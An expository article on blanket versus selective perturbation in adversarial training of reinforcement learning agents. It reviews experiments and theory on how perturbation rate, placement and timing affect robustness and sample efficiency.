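# Blanket perturbation in adversarial training of reinforcement learning agents, and its cost in samples

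## What is blanket perturbation, and why might it waste samples?

Blanket perturbation is a way of training reinforcement learning agents to withstand attack, in which the trainer corrupts the agent's observations with the same probability in every state. Behzadan and Hsu (2019) introduced the term in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* to describe what they took to be the usual practice, which they argued makes agents need more experience than they should. Gathering experience is the main burden of reinforcement learning. On a physical robot it takes time and can break things, and even in simulation a hard task can take millions of steps.

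Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the environment's state and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced upright on it. The state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of its tip), and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step the run lasts. One observation, one action and one reward make up an environment step, and researchers count samples in these steps. An agent is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer steps to reach a stated level of performance. An episode is one run from start to finish. In Behzadan and Hsu's version of cart-pole, it ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays too far from the centre, or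 after 500 steps.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the total reward it collects is its return. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ a little below 1. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Q-values obey a recursion:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

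Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The gap between Q-values in a state measures how much reward the agent loses by making a mistake there. If the pole is upright and still, the agent can correct a push in the wrong direction at the next step, but it probably can't if the pole is already leaning at 11 degrees. The leaning pole is an example of a critical state, where a wrong action loses much more future reward than in most other states.

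A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates Q-values. The agent stores each environment step in a replay memory and trains the network on random batches from it. For each step in a batch, it moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target on the right-hand side of the equation above, which it computes with an older copy of the network so that the target doesn't shift at every update. Random draws break the correlation between consecutive steps and let the agent train on a single environment step many times. They also keep old experience in use for a long time; the replay memory of Behzadan and Hsu's cart-pole agent held 50,000 steps. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it takes a random one to learn about actions it would otherwise neglect.

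### Corrupting what the agent sees

Neural networks have a well-known weakness, the adversarial example: an input that someone has altered very slightly, in just the way that makes the network's output go wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, finds such an alteration in one calculation:

$$x' = x + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x,y)\right)$$

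J is the network's error on input x when the right output is y. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each component of x would raise that error, and the method moves every component in that direction by the same small amount η, the perturbation size. (Many papers use ε for this size, which can be confused with the exploration rate.) For a DQN agent, y is the action that the agent currently rates best.

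A linear model shows why a tiny η is enough. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, and each weight is 0.01 in absolute value. If every input moves by 0.01 in the direction that increases the output, the output rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the inputs move by the same amount in random directions, their effects mostly cancel and the output typically changes by about 0.01.

In papers on the subject, "state perturbation" usually means changing the agent's observation, not the state of the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalizes this with an adversary that replaces the true state s with some ν(s) from a set of allowed substitutes. The agent acts on ν(s) while the environment remains in s. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*,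 note that few studies perturb the environment itself. As Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a corrupted observation alters the rest of an episode only if it changes the agent's action at that step. In a pole-balancing task, for example, if the agent would have pushed left anyway, the pole moves exactly as it would have without the perturbation.

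Adversarial training puts such corruptions into the learning process. For a DQN agent, one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. With probability p, the adversary computes a change of size at most η and the agent observes the altered state. Otherwise the agent observes s itself.
3. The agent picks an action on the strength of what it observed, or at random with probability ε.
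4. The environment carries out the action from the true state s, and returns a reward and a next state.
5. The agent stores the step in its replay memory, draws a batch of old steps and updates its network.

Each pass uses one environment step whether or not the adversary intervenes in it. Calculating a perturbation takes computing time but doesn't use up a sample.

In this loop, the trainer chooses how often to perturb (the probability p), in which states, and how strongly (η). Blanket perturbation settles only the choice of states. It uses the same p in every state, but p can be 0.1 or 1, and η can take any value. Selective perturbation instead makes the probability depend on the state. Schott and colleagues likewise discuss magnitude and frequency as separate settings, and treat the timing of attacks as a further matter of strategy. Because the agent passes through some states far more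 often than others, a blanket scheme perturbs each state in proportion to its visits. If critical states make up 5% of an agent's steps, they get about 5% of the perturbations.

### The complaint of 2019

Behzadan and Hsu argue that current procedures harm sample efficiency by giving all states an equal probability of perturbation, even though perturbations in some states produce more regret (lost return) than in others. They propose a procedure that accounts for this difference through the agent's exploration.

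The premise about regret is hard to dispute, since cart-pole alone supports it. The inference from regret to sample efficiency is weaker. The paper claims that blanket perturbation harms sample efficiency, which is measured in environment steps, but the claimed benefit of its remedy is that training needs fewer perturbed observations. A trainer can reduce one of these quantities without changing the other, and at this point the paper gives no derivation or measurement connecting them. It cites two schemes as examples of blanket perturbation, but whether either fits the description needs checking.

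Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, take an agent that already performs well after ordinary training and retrain it under attack. Their adversary tries to make the agent take the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value. Earlier FGSM attacks on agents only tried to push them off the best action, which need not lead to the worst. The adversary turns the Q-values into probabilities and computes which way to move the observation to make the worst action more likely. It then tries points at random distances along that direction, checks which action the agent would choose at each, looks up that action's value in the true state, and keeps the most damaging point. In retraining they sampled 200 times. The perturbation size was 0.03 for a simulated one-legged hopper and 0.05 for a two-legged runner called half-cheetah, with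 states scaled from 0 to 1.

The adversary runs this search at every step, so p is in effect 1 and the "equal probability" description holds. But whether a state is actually perturbed may well depend on the state, because the search keeps a candidate only when it leads to a less valuable action than the agent's best. If no point within reach does so, the search finds nothing. The pseudocode has no rule for that case, but the natural reading is that the agent then sees the true state. If so, the scheme is already somewhat selective, although it selects states by how easily the agent errs in them, without considering how harmful the error is.

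The experiments give only indirect evidence about whether blanket perturbation wastes samples. Pattanaik and colleagues tested their agents in altered physics, for instance with a heavier cart or a longer pole, and averaged 100 episodes for each setting over four random seeds. The retrained agents collected more reward than ordinary ones across a wide range of settings, and both kinds had trained for the same number of steps. Perturbing every step therefore improved robustness to changed physics without a longer training run. The comparison didn't include a selective scheme, so we can't tell whether one would have achieved the same robustness in fewer steps. It also provides little evidence about attacked return, the reward that an agent collects under a stated attack, which is the usual measure of robustness in later work.

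The second scheme, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), is a poor fit for the description. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) train a second policy, the adversary, to apply forces to the robot's body, such as to the hopper's foot or to the half-cheetah's torso and both feet. They leave the agent's observations unchanged. At every step, both policies see the true state, the agent chooses an action and the adversary chooses a force, and the simulator uses both to compute the next state. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Training alternates between improving the agent over several batches of fresh episodes while the adversary stays fixed, and improving the adversary while the agent stays fixed.

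The adversary may act at every step, but the force it applies depends on the state. Pinto and colleagues plotted the forces that their adversary had learned to apply to an inverted pendulum on a cart. When the cart stood still and the pole already leaned, the adversary pushed to increase the lean. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up still more. They compare this with hard-example mining, which trains a classifier on the cases that are hardest for it and is close to the opposite of treating all states alike. The 2019 description still has some basis, because this design does not penalize the adversary for using force, so it has no incentive to hold back in states where a push achieves little.

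RARL uses extra samples because episodes in the adversary's phase update only the adversary. If the two phases are equally long, half of all environment steps do not directly train the agent, and this would still be true if the adversary pushed only in critical states. Later criticism of RARL has focused on the adversary's strength rather than the even spread of its attacks. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lists unstable training and trouble converging, even on simple linear control problems with quadratic costs. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) points to adversaries that learn faster than the agent and so produce disturbances too aggressive for it to learn from. Pinto and colleagues had themselves warned that very large forces destabilise learning.

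Some schemes match the definition exactly, though the complaint doesn't cite them as examples. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) had an adversary perturb each observation of an Atari-playing DQN agent with a fixed probability, and compared several values of that probability. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues also decided at random whether to add a perturbation at each time step, with the same probability throughout an episode. They had to raise that probability gradually during training to get their policies to converge. The complaint therefore applies to real schemes, including one of Behzadan's own.

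### Counting perturbations and counting steps

An example shows when selective perturbation could save samples. Suppose each episode of a task lasts 100 steps, 5 of which decide the outcome. Suppose also that an agent becomes robust once it has seen 1,000 perturbed observations at deciding steps, and that perturbations at the other 95 steps neither help nor hurt.

Under blanket perturbation with p = 0.4, each episode yields 5 × 0.4 = 2 useful perturbations. The agent needs 500 episodes, or 50,000 environment steps, during which the adversary makes 20,000 perturbations, 19,000 of them useless. If the adversary leaves the other 95 steps in each episode alone and keeps p = 0.4 at the 5 deciding steps, it makes only 1,000 perturbations, but the agent still gets 2 useful ones per episode and still needs 50,000 steps. The agent needs fewer samples only when the adversary raises p at the deciding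 steps to 1. Each episode then yields 5 useful perturbations, and 200 episodes are enough.

| Scheme | p at deciding steps | p elsewhere | Episodes | Environment steps | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 0.4 | 0.4 | 500 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Selective | 0.4 | 0 | 500 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Selective | 1 | 0 | 200 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Blanket | 1 | 1 | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

In general, if a fraction f of steps are deciding ones, the adversary perturbs those with probability $p_d$, and the agent needs K useful perturbations, then the number of environment steps is

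$$N = \frac{K}{f \, p_d}$$

The formula doesn't include the probability of perturbation at the other steps. This is a problem for the complaint, because the schemes it cites already perturb at every step. They correspond to the last row of the table, so by this measure alone a selective scheme could not save any samples.

A selective scheme does save computing time. With a search like that of Pattanaik and colleagues, at 200 candidates per perturbation, blanket perturbation at p = 0.4 requires 4 million candidate evaluations, and the selective version at the same p requires 200,000. Recognising the deciding steps also takes computation. Schott and colleagues put the simpler timing rules at one extra run of the network per step, or 50,000 runs here, so most of the saving remains. With FGSM, which needs only one forward and one backward run through the network per perturbation, the saving could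 nearly vanish. Computing time may matter most to someone training in a fast simulator, while the number of steps probably matters most on a real robot.

Blanket perturbation could still waste samples if perturbations at ordinary steps do harm, and there are reasons to think they might. A corrupted observation at an ordinary step can lead to a wrong action, and enough wrong actions can end an episode before it reaches the critical steps. If that happened in 40% of the episodes in the example, the agent would have to start about 833 episodes instead of 500 to collect its 1,000 useful perturbations, although the failed episodes would be shorter. Perturbed records also fill the replay memory and may distort the Q-values that the agent learns from them. However, perturbations at ordinary steps may also do some good. Behzadan and Hsu explain adversarial training as a form of data augmentation,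 in which altered copies of the input teach the network to respond smoothly to small changes, and their explanation does not limit this benefit to critical states.

Raising p at the deciding steps may also have a drawback. In the example at p = 0.4, the agent goes through 2,500 deciding steps, and 1,500 of them are uncorrupted. At p = 1 all of them are corrupted, so the agent has to learn the right action in its most important states from corrupted observations alone.

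## How does learning change as more states are perturbed?

An agent that rarely sees an uncorrupted observation may adapt to the corruption or stop learning anything useful. Behzadan and Munir provided early evidence on this in 2017 with DQN agents that played the Atari games Breakout and Pong. They set p to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1, so the comparison varied the amount of blanket perturbation but not its placement.

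### Fall and recovery in two Atari games

The attacker knew the agent's current network and used FGSM to push the agent off its best action. It could change each pixel by at most 0.004, about one brightness level in 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The idea of attacking only some frames came from Kos and Song's *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), which also gave preliminary evidence that retraining on FGSM perturbations makes agents more resilient. In both games the attacks began when the agent's average return was at or near its best, so the experiment measured how a competent agent copes with a sudden change rather than how a beginner learns under attack.

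At p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, the return fell almost steadily to a minimum and then recovered. At p = 0.8 and p = 1, it fell and did not recover during the experiment. Behzadan and Munir then tested the agents without any perturbation. The agents that had recovered earned almost as much reward as the original agent, while the other two groups earned much less. In a final test, agents with adversarial training withstood an attack on every frame better than agents without it. Apparently, an agent can gain some protection against a constant attack without being trained under one.

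Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the agent has collected enough perturbed observations for the random batches from its replay memory to reflect the new conditions. That could explain why the return falls before it rises, but it can't explain the failures, because an agent at p = 0.8 collects perturbed observations twice as fast as one at p = 0.4 and by this account should recover sooner.

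The agent's exploration method also made a difference. Some agents took occasional random actions, and others used NoisyNet, which adds adjustable random noise to the network's weights. The NoisyNet agents' return fell further but began to recover in fewer iterations. The agents that took random actions did better in the final test, perhaps because their slower recovery exposed them to a wider variety of perturbed frames. If so, the agent that recovers its return in the fewest steps isn't necessarily the one that becomes robust in the fewest steps. Which method does better during training may also depend on the attacker. In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (2018), where the attacker could not see inside the agent's network, ordinary DQN agents deteriorated in all three games. NoisyNet agents deteriorated much less, and in one game,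 Assault, the attack hardly affected them.

### The argument for a threshold of one half

Behzadan and Hsu tried to explain the pattern by analyzing the temporal-difference error, the gap between the target that a DQN agent computes from a stored step and its current estimate. They assumed that the adversary perturbs a state with probability p and that every perturbation changes the agent's action.

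When the adversary perturbs states, two kinds of record in the replay memory can begin with the same observation s. In a nominal record, the environment was in s, and the reward and next state followed from s. In a perturbed record, the environment was in another state that the adversary had made to look like s. The agent took the action it prefers in s, but the reward and next state followed from the other state. The memory now holds records with the same observation and action but different results.

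Let V(s) be the agent's estimate of the value of s, and let $T_{nom}$ and $T_{adv}$ be the average targets, r + γV(s′), from nominal and perturbed records. If a fraction q of the records that begin with s are perturbed, and the agent draws records uniformly, the expected error is

$$E = (1-q)\,T_{nom} + q\,T_{adv} - V(s) = \left[T_{nom} - V(s)\right] + q\,(T_{adv} - T_{nom})$$

The bracket is the error the agent would have without an adversary, and the last term is the bias that perturbation adds. With a nominal target of 10 and a perturbed target of 4, the bias is −1.2 at q = 0.2 and −4.8 at q = 0.8. (Behzadan and Hsu weight the two targets by the probability of drawing each kind of record from the whole memory, but subtract V(s) in full. Their equation balances only if we restrict it to draws that begin with s, as here.)

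They next ask when the bias shrinks as training goes on. Their answer is that the probability of drawing a nominal record must keep rising from one training iteration i to the next:

$$p^{nom}_{i+1}(s) > p^{nom}_{i}(s)$$

For an adversary that doesn't aim at a particular action, they write that this condition reduces to $p^{nom}_{i+1}(s) > p$ for every state s, which they interpret as p < 0.5. That interpretation makes sense if the nominal share is 1 − p, because 1 − p > p only when p < 0.5.

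The reduction itself doesn't follow. The first condition compares the nominal share with its own earlier value, while the second compares it with the rate of attack. Suppose the memory holds M records, all of them nominal when the attack begins. After n steps at a constant p, the nominal share is

$$1 - p\,\frac{n}{M} \quad \text{for } n \le M, \qquad 1 - p \quad \text{afterwards}$$

These are averages, since chance decides which steps the adversary perturbs. At p = 0.2, the nominal share falls from 100% to 80% and stays there. The share never grows at any constant p above zero, so the requirement fails even at the two values where the Atari agents recovered. Nominal records of a particular state may become more common if the agent learns to visit that state more often. But the probabilities for all states add up to the overall nominal share, so they can't all rise while that share is constant.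 To meet the requirement for every state, the trainer would have to lower p during training.

A lasting bias needn't prevent recovery either. Once the mixture in the memory settles, the agent can learn values suited to a world in which some of its observations are false, and that is roughly what adversarial training is for. The agent's behaviour changes only if the mixture changes which action has the highest value. Say that one action is better by G when the observation s is genuine, and another is better by H when it is false. The averaged values favour the first action as long as

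$$(1-q)\,G > q\,H, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \frac{G}{G+H}$$

The threshold is one half only if G and H are equal. If G is 8 and H is 2, the first action ranks first until q reaches 0.8. If G is 2 and H is 8, it ranks first only until q reaches 0.2. Different states would then have different thresholds, so we shouldn't expect one threshold to hold for a whole task.

The number of actions gives a better reason than replay memory for a threshold of one half in cart-pole. The agent has two actions, so an adversary that always succeeds makes it choose the one it considers worse on a fraction p of steps. At p = 0.5, the agent is equally likely to push either way and has no control over the cart. In a game with four actions, where the adversary spreads the errors evenly over the other three, the agent loses control only at p = 0.75. Real FGSM attacks sometimes fail, which would raise both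 thresholds.

### The cart-pole check

Behzadan and Hsu tested their analysis on a cart-pole DQN agent, using the same four values of p and again starting the attacks after the agent had reached its best performance. The agent recovered fairly quickly when p was 0.2 or 0.4, but when p was 0.8 or 1 it did not recover within the training period they observed.

In the two failed runs, the return peaked early and then faded around 50,000 steps after the attack began. The replay memory holds 50,000 records, so the last unperturbed records from before the attack disappeared at about that point. The timing supports the idea that the contents of the memory matter, but it doesn't specifically support a threshold of one half, because perturbed records would make up half of the memory earlier, after 31,250 steps at p = 0.8 and 25,000 at p = 1.

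The analysis also assumes that the agent draws records uniformly from its memory, but the paper's settings for its cart-pole agent list prioritized replay, which draws records with large errors more often. Perturbed records probably have large errors because they contradict nominal ones. If the agent in this test used those settings, perturbed records would have been more common in its training batches than in its memory, and p would no longer measure their share of the batches.

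Neither study tested a value between 0.4 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.45, 0.6 or 0.75 would fit the results as well as 0.5 does, and so would a gradual slowdown with no threshold. If recovery requires a certain number of uncorrupted steps, it would take three times as long at p = 0.8, where 20% of steps are uncorrupted, as at p = 0.4, where 60% are. A run that was long enough at p = 0.4 could then easily be too short at p = 0.8. Recovery would be impossible only at p = 1. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2019 study was designed to explain a pattern that the Atari experiments had already shown.

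The experiments do show that blanket perturbation can cost samples. Even when an agent recovers, it spends many environment steps performing worse than before, and above some rate the loss can outlast the experiment. But they can't show that the even spread of perturbations is to blame, since neither study varied where the perturbations fell. An agent at p = 0.8 receives twice as many as one at p = 0.4, in critical and ordinary states alike, and the number alone could account for the damage. To test placement, an experimenter would have to keep the average rate at, say, 0.4, spread the perturbations evenly for one group of agents and concentrate them in certain states for another, and count the environment steps that each group needs. (Whether theory predicts a difference in that count is a separate matter.)

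### Higher rates in later work

Agents can still learn when more than half of their observations are perturbed. Pattanaik and colleagues attacked their agents, including a variant of DQN, at every step of retraining, and the agents became more robust to changed physics.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. They trained simulated robots with an adversary present for none, half or all of the data collection. Their agents learn from a replay memory, as DQN does, but a separate policy network chooses the actions. Training lasted 1 million environment steps for half-cheetah and 3 million for Ant (a four-legged robot with 111 numbers in its observation), regardless of how much of the data collection included the adversary. The worst attacked return is the lowest of the average returns under several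 kinds of attack.

| Task | Adversary present during data collection | Nominal return | Worst attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| Half-cheetah | 50% | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| Half-cheetah | 100% | 6,100 | 3,329 |
| Ant | 0% | 6,062 | 40 |
| Ant | 50% | 6,719 | 2,757 |
| Ant | 100% | 6,069 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 100%, gradually strengthened | 6,420 | 3,022 |

On half-cheetah, attacked return rises and nominal return falls as more states are perturbed, with no abrupt change at 50%. Whether p = 1 is a good choice therefore depends on which return the trainer values more. On Ant, the large gain in attacked return comes between 0% and 50%. The remaining differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, whose standard deviations run from about 1,300 to 2,300. The agents in the 0% rows didn't receive ordinary training, because their network updates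 still accounted for an adversary. Each setting's figures come from a single trained agent, the median of eight.

Full perturbation made training on Ant less reliable. Three of eight runs got stuck in a poor policy, compared with the usual two, but that difference is too small to mean much by itself. When Nakanishi and colleagues kept the adversary throughout training but strengthened it gradually over the first 2.7 million steps, all eight runs learned stably. They suspect that a strong adversary at the start fills the memory with experience from an agent that can't yet do anything well. In a related method with a separately trained adversary, they found that constant attack made the agent too pessimistic to learn properly, especially on Ant, and they chose an even mix of attacked and unattacked experience.

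Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, varied p during training. Their adversary distorts the commands to a robot's joints but not its observations. They first trained each agent on a fixed set of expert recordings, then trained it further under attack. In one version, p rose steadily to a maximum between 0.1 and 1. Higher maxima improved performance under attack but worsened nominal performance on all three of their robots. They attribute the drop in nominal performance to the replay memory filling up with perturbed steps, which leaves the agent too little training in normal conditions.

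Their alternative is to adjust p to the agent's progress. After each periodic test they change it by

$$\Delta p = k\,(\bar R_n - \bar R_{n-1})$$

where $\bar R_n$ is a smoothed average of test scores and k is a constant. The probability rises while the agent improves and falls when it gets worse. They support this with a short argument. Suppose that practice at the current p raises the agent's expected return by ΔJ, and that a change in p can alter the return by at most L times the size of the change. The return then can't fall overall as long as

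$$|\Delta p| \le \frac{\Delta J}{L}$$

If L is 100 and training has raised the agent's return by 2 points, the trainer can safely raise p by 0.02. A jump from 0 to 0.8, as in the DQN experiments, could lower the return by up to 80 points at once. But the guarantee applies to the return at the current p, so it doesn't by itself prevent nominal return from falling.

On the hopper, the agent needed more samples when p rose slowly. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. After 1 million steps, the agent scored 83.5 under attack with p fixed at 0.5, 87.9 with the adaptive rule and 30.7 with the steady rise, which took 2 million steps to reach 85.2. Ayabe and colleagues gave the steady rise the same average p over the whole of training as the adaptive rule, so the same amount of perturbation, spread differently over time, led to different results along the way. This is some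 evidence that placement can matter, although it concerns when in training the perturbations fell, not which states they fell in. The nominal scores are less consistent. The adaptive rule trailed by 75.0 to 86.8 after 2 million steps but led by 97.5 to 76.5 after 3 million.

### Delaying the first perturbation

Trainers can also wait until the agent has learned the task before perturbing it. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) did this in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, using a driving simulator in which the adversary briefly takes over the car's controls. When they introduced the adversary too early, such as at the start of training, the agent could not earn any reward. They therefore let the agent drive undisturbed for 550,000 steps. Its exploration rate reached its final value of 0.02 at 500,000 steps, and they allowed another 50,000 for learning to settle. After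 that, the adversary took one step for every ten of the agent's, or about 9% of the total.

This schedule produced more robust drivers. Agents trained with the adversary scored −1.0 under attack, compared with −2.5 for otherwise similar agents trained without it, on a scale where crashes and similar failures score negatively. Pan and colleagues report only one starting time, though, so we can't tell whether the agent needed all 550,000 steps or fewer would have been enough.

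*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) compares starting adversarial training early with starting it late. It set an untrained agent against an untrained adversary, an untrained agent against a trained adversary, and a trained agent against targeted attacks. Only the agent that was already trained became robust. That agent had also trained for more steps in total, so it is hard to separate the benefit of the delay from the benefit of the extra steps.

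Ayabe and colleagues' comparison has a similar difficulty. On Ant, their agents scored 91.6 under attack if they had first trained on the expert recordings, and 24.0 if they had trained under attack from scratch, without the recordings. Even with no attack, the agents trained from scratch scored 34.4, against 130.0 for the others, so most of the gap probably reflects how well each group had learned to walk. Ayabe and colleagues count only the agent's steps in the environment during the second stage as samples. That is reasonable if the recordings already exist, but collecting them would take additional steps.

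Perturbation usually starts only after a period of ordinary training. Schott and colleagues describe adversarial training as classically beginning with an agent already trained to convergence, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes ordinary training followed by phases with perturbation. The agents in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also start with ordinary training before they face attacks whose strength varies by state. Blanket perturbation therefore typically begins in the second stage of training, and a fair count of the samples it requires has to include the first stage.

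The DQN agents that failed at p = 0.8 and p = 1 had all mastered their tasks before the attacks began, so competence at the start doesn't guarantee success. Wang and Liu point out that an attack can disable a trained agent so badly that it earns no reward, which leaves reinforcement learning with no reward to learn from. They therefore start with supervised learning, which trains the agent to behave in the perturbed environment much as it did in the original one. Once the agent can earn some reward again, they switch to reinforcement learning, with episodes that start from a mixture of conditions.

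## Does perturbing every state at the same rate cost more samples in theory?

When an adversary perturbs every state at the same rate, the cost in samples depends on what it perturbs. If it overrides the agent's actions, the agent can learn a robust policy in about as many episodes as it would need to learn the task without an adversary. If it blanks out every observation, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length.

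Theorists compare algorithms by sample complexity, the number of episodes an algorithm needs to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected return is within ξ (usually written ε) of the best possible. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) calls finding such a policy best policy identification. This number must be enough for every problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, so the hardest one determines it. Multiplying by H converts episodes into environment steps.

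Sample complexity usually grows with 1/ξ². The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that many proofs embed a bandit problem in one state, with a row of slot machines whose chances of paying out are unknown. Suppose one machine pays out 50% of the time and another 55%. After 100 plays of a machine, its observed average is typically off by about 5 percentage points, as large as the difference the agent is trying to detect. If the difference were half as large, the agent would need four times as many plays.

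### An adversary that takes over at random

The closest formal model of a blanket scheme comes from Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In their probabilistic action robust decision process, the agent chooses an action in every state, but with probability p an adversary takes over and performs the worst possible action instead. The agent's aim is to maximize its return against the most damaging adversary. With a fixed horizon, the best achievable values satisfy

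$$V(s) = (1-p)\max_a Q(s,a) + p\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state. The right-hand side equals the best Q-value minus p times the gap between the best and the worst. At p = 0.2, a state with Q-values of 10 and 9 is worth 9.8, and a state with Q-values of 10 and 0 is worth 8. The adversary takes over equally often in both, but it does ten times as much damage in the second.

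An agent that learns these values will therefore avoid critical states when it has a reasonable alternative. In cliff walking, a standard grid task, the shortest route passes ten squares along the edge of a cliff. If an adversary pushes the agent towards the cliff with probability 0.2 at each square, the agent gets past without falling only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). One row further from the edge, the agent falls only if it is pushed twice in a row. The agent can learn to take this detour even though the adversary pushes at the same rate everywhere.

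Tessler and colleagues proved that some optimal policy in their first model is deterministic, so the agent doesn't have to randomize. It may have to in their second model, where the adversary mixes a limited amount of its own action into every action the agent takes, like a constant force rather than a sudden push. In experiments with simulated robots, training against these adversaries improved performance even when nothing was perturbed. But their methods for small problems assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are known, so they don't show how many samples an agent needs to learn them.

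### The number of episodes under random takeover

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, supplied that count with an algorithm called ARRLC. It keeps two estimates of every Q-value, one deliberately too high and one deliberately too low, and repeats four steps:

1. The agent observes the true state.
2. With probability 1 − p, the algorithm plays the action with the highest optimistic estimate. With probability p, it plays the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate, as the adversary would.
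3. It records the state, the action actually played, the reward and the next state, and updates its estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities.
4. After the episode, it recalculates both sets of Q-values from the last step back to the first. The margin between them shrinks for actions it has tried more often.

The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values of the starting state limits how far the current policy can be from the best one. The algorithm returns the policy with the smallest gap.

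Up to a constant and a squared logarithm, the number of episodes it needs is

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\xi^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\xi}$$

The first term dominates once ξ is below 1/S. (The paper gives the threshold as H/S, which doesn't follow from the formula as stated.) Without an adversary, no reinforcement learning algorithm can guarantee success in fewer than about SAH³/ξ² episodes. So at high accuracy, robustness to uniform takeover increases the number of episodes needed by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

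This takes fewer episodes than treating the problem as a general two-player game. In such a game both players act at once, so a learner may have to try every pair of actions. When both players have A actions, the comparable algorithm that Liu, Liu and colleagues cite needs A times as many episodes. Under random takeover, only one player's action reaches the environment at each step, so the learner only has to learn the effects of A actions in each state.

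The argument that no algorithm can do better is incomplete, because the robust problem being the ordinary one at p = 0 doesn't establish the same minimum number of samples at every other p. At p = 1 the agent has no influence, so all policies are equally good and it needs no samples. A simple bandit suggests that the minimum may fall as p rises between 0 and 1. Picking the wrong machine matters only when the adversary doesn't overrule the agent, so the expected loss is 1 − p times the difference between the machines. For the same accuracy, the agent can therefore ignore larger differences between machines and needs about (1 − p)² as many plays, or 64% at p = 0.2.

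For modest values of p, selective perturbation therefore can't reduce the number of samples much on the hardest problems. It could still help more on easier ones, since a worst-case count doesn't describe a typical task.

### Whether the agent needs perturbed experience

ARRLC trains in an environment with no outside attacker and produces the adversary's actions itself. At p = 0.2, it plays about 20 adversarial actions in a 100-step episode. But a takeover doesn't change how the environment responds to an action. A push to the left moves the cart the same way whether the agent or the adversary chose it. If the agent already had good estimates of the rewards and transitions for every action in every state, it could calculate a robust policy from the equation for V(s) without any perturbed steps. It could also use the same estimates to calculate separate policies for p = 0.1 and p = 0.3.

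Takeovers therefore help the agent explore here, by bringing it into states that a good policy rarely visits but must know how to handle, such as the edge of the cliff. Ordinary exploration may sometimes be enough. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that simplified versions of its method did better under this kind of attack than under other adversaries. It suggests this may be because the agent and adversary share the same actions, so the agent learns both policies through its own exploration.

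Clean experience is not enough if the disturbance can lead to states that the agent's own actions can't reach. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves this with a problem of two states and two actions, in which the disturbance alters the transition probabilities. The agent never learns how to act in the bad state because it doesn't reach that state in training, and its losses grow in proportion to the number of episodes. For a robot, a changed friction coefficient or a broken joint could be such a disturbance.

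### An adversary that blanks every observation

Perturbing observations can require far more samples. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) construct a problem with a good state, a bad state and a dummy state. The episode begins in the good state. At each step, one of two actions keeps the agent there, and the other sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The agent's only reward is 1, which it earns if it ends the episode in the good state. The attacker replaces every observation with the dummy state.

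The problem works like a combination lock. Suppose the agent makes three choices, each left or right, and the correct combination out of the eight is left, right, right. An agent that sees the true states can find it one choice at a time. If it starts with right, it immediately sees the bad state and knows to start with left in the next episode. Each failure reveals one correct choice, so the agent succeeds by its fourth episode at the latest. An agent that sees only the dummy state learns from a failure that the combination was wrong, but not which choice was at fault, so it may need eight episodes.

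| Choices per episode | Most episodes needed, true observations | Most episodes needed, dummy observations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
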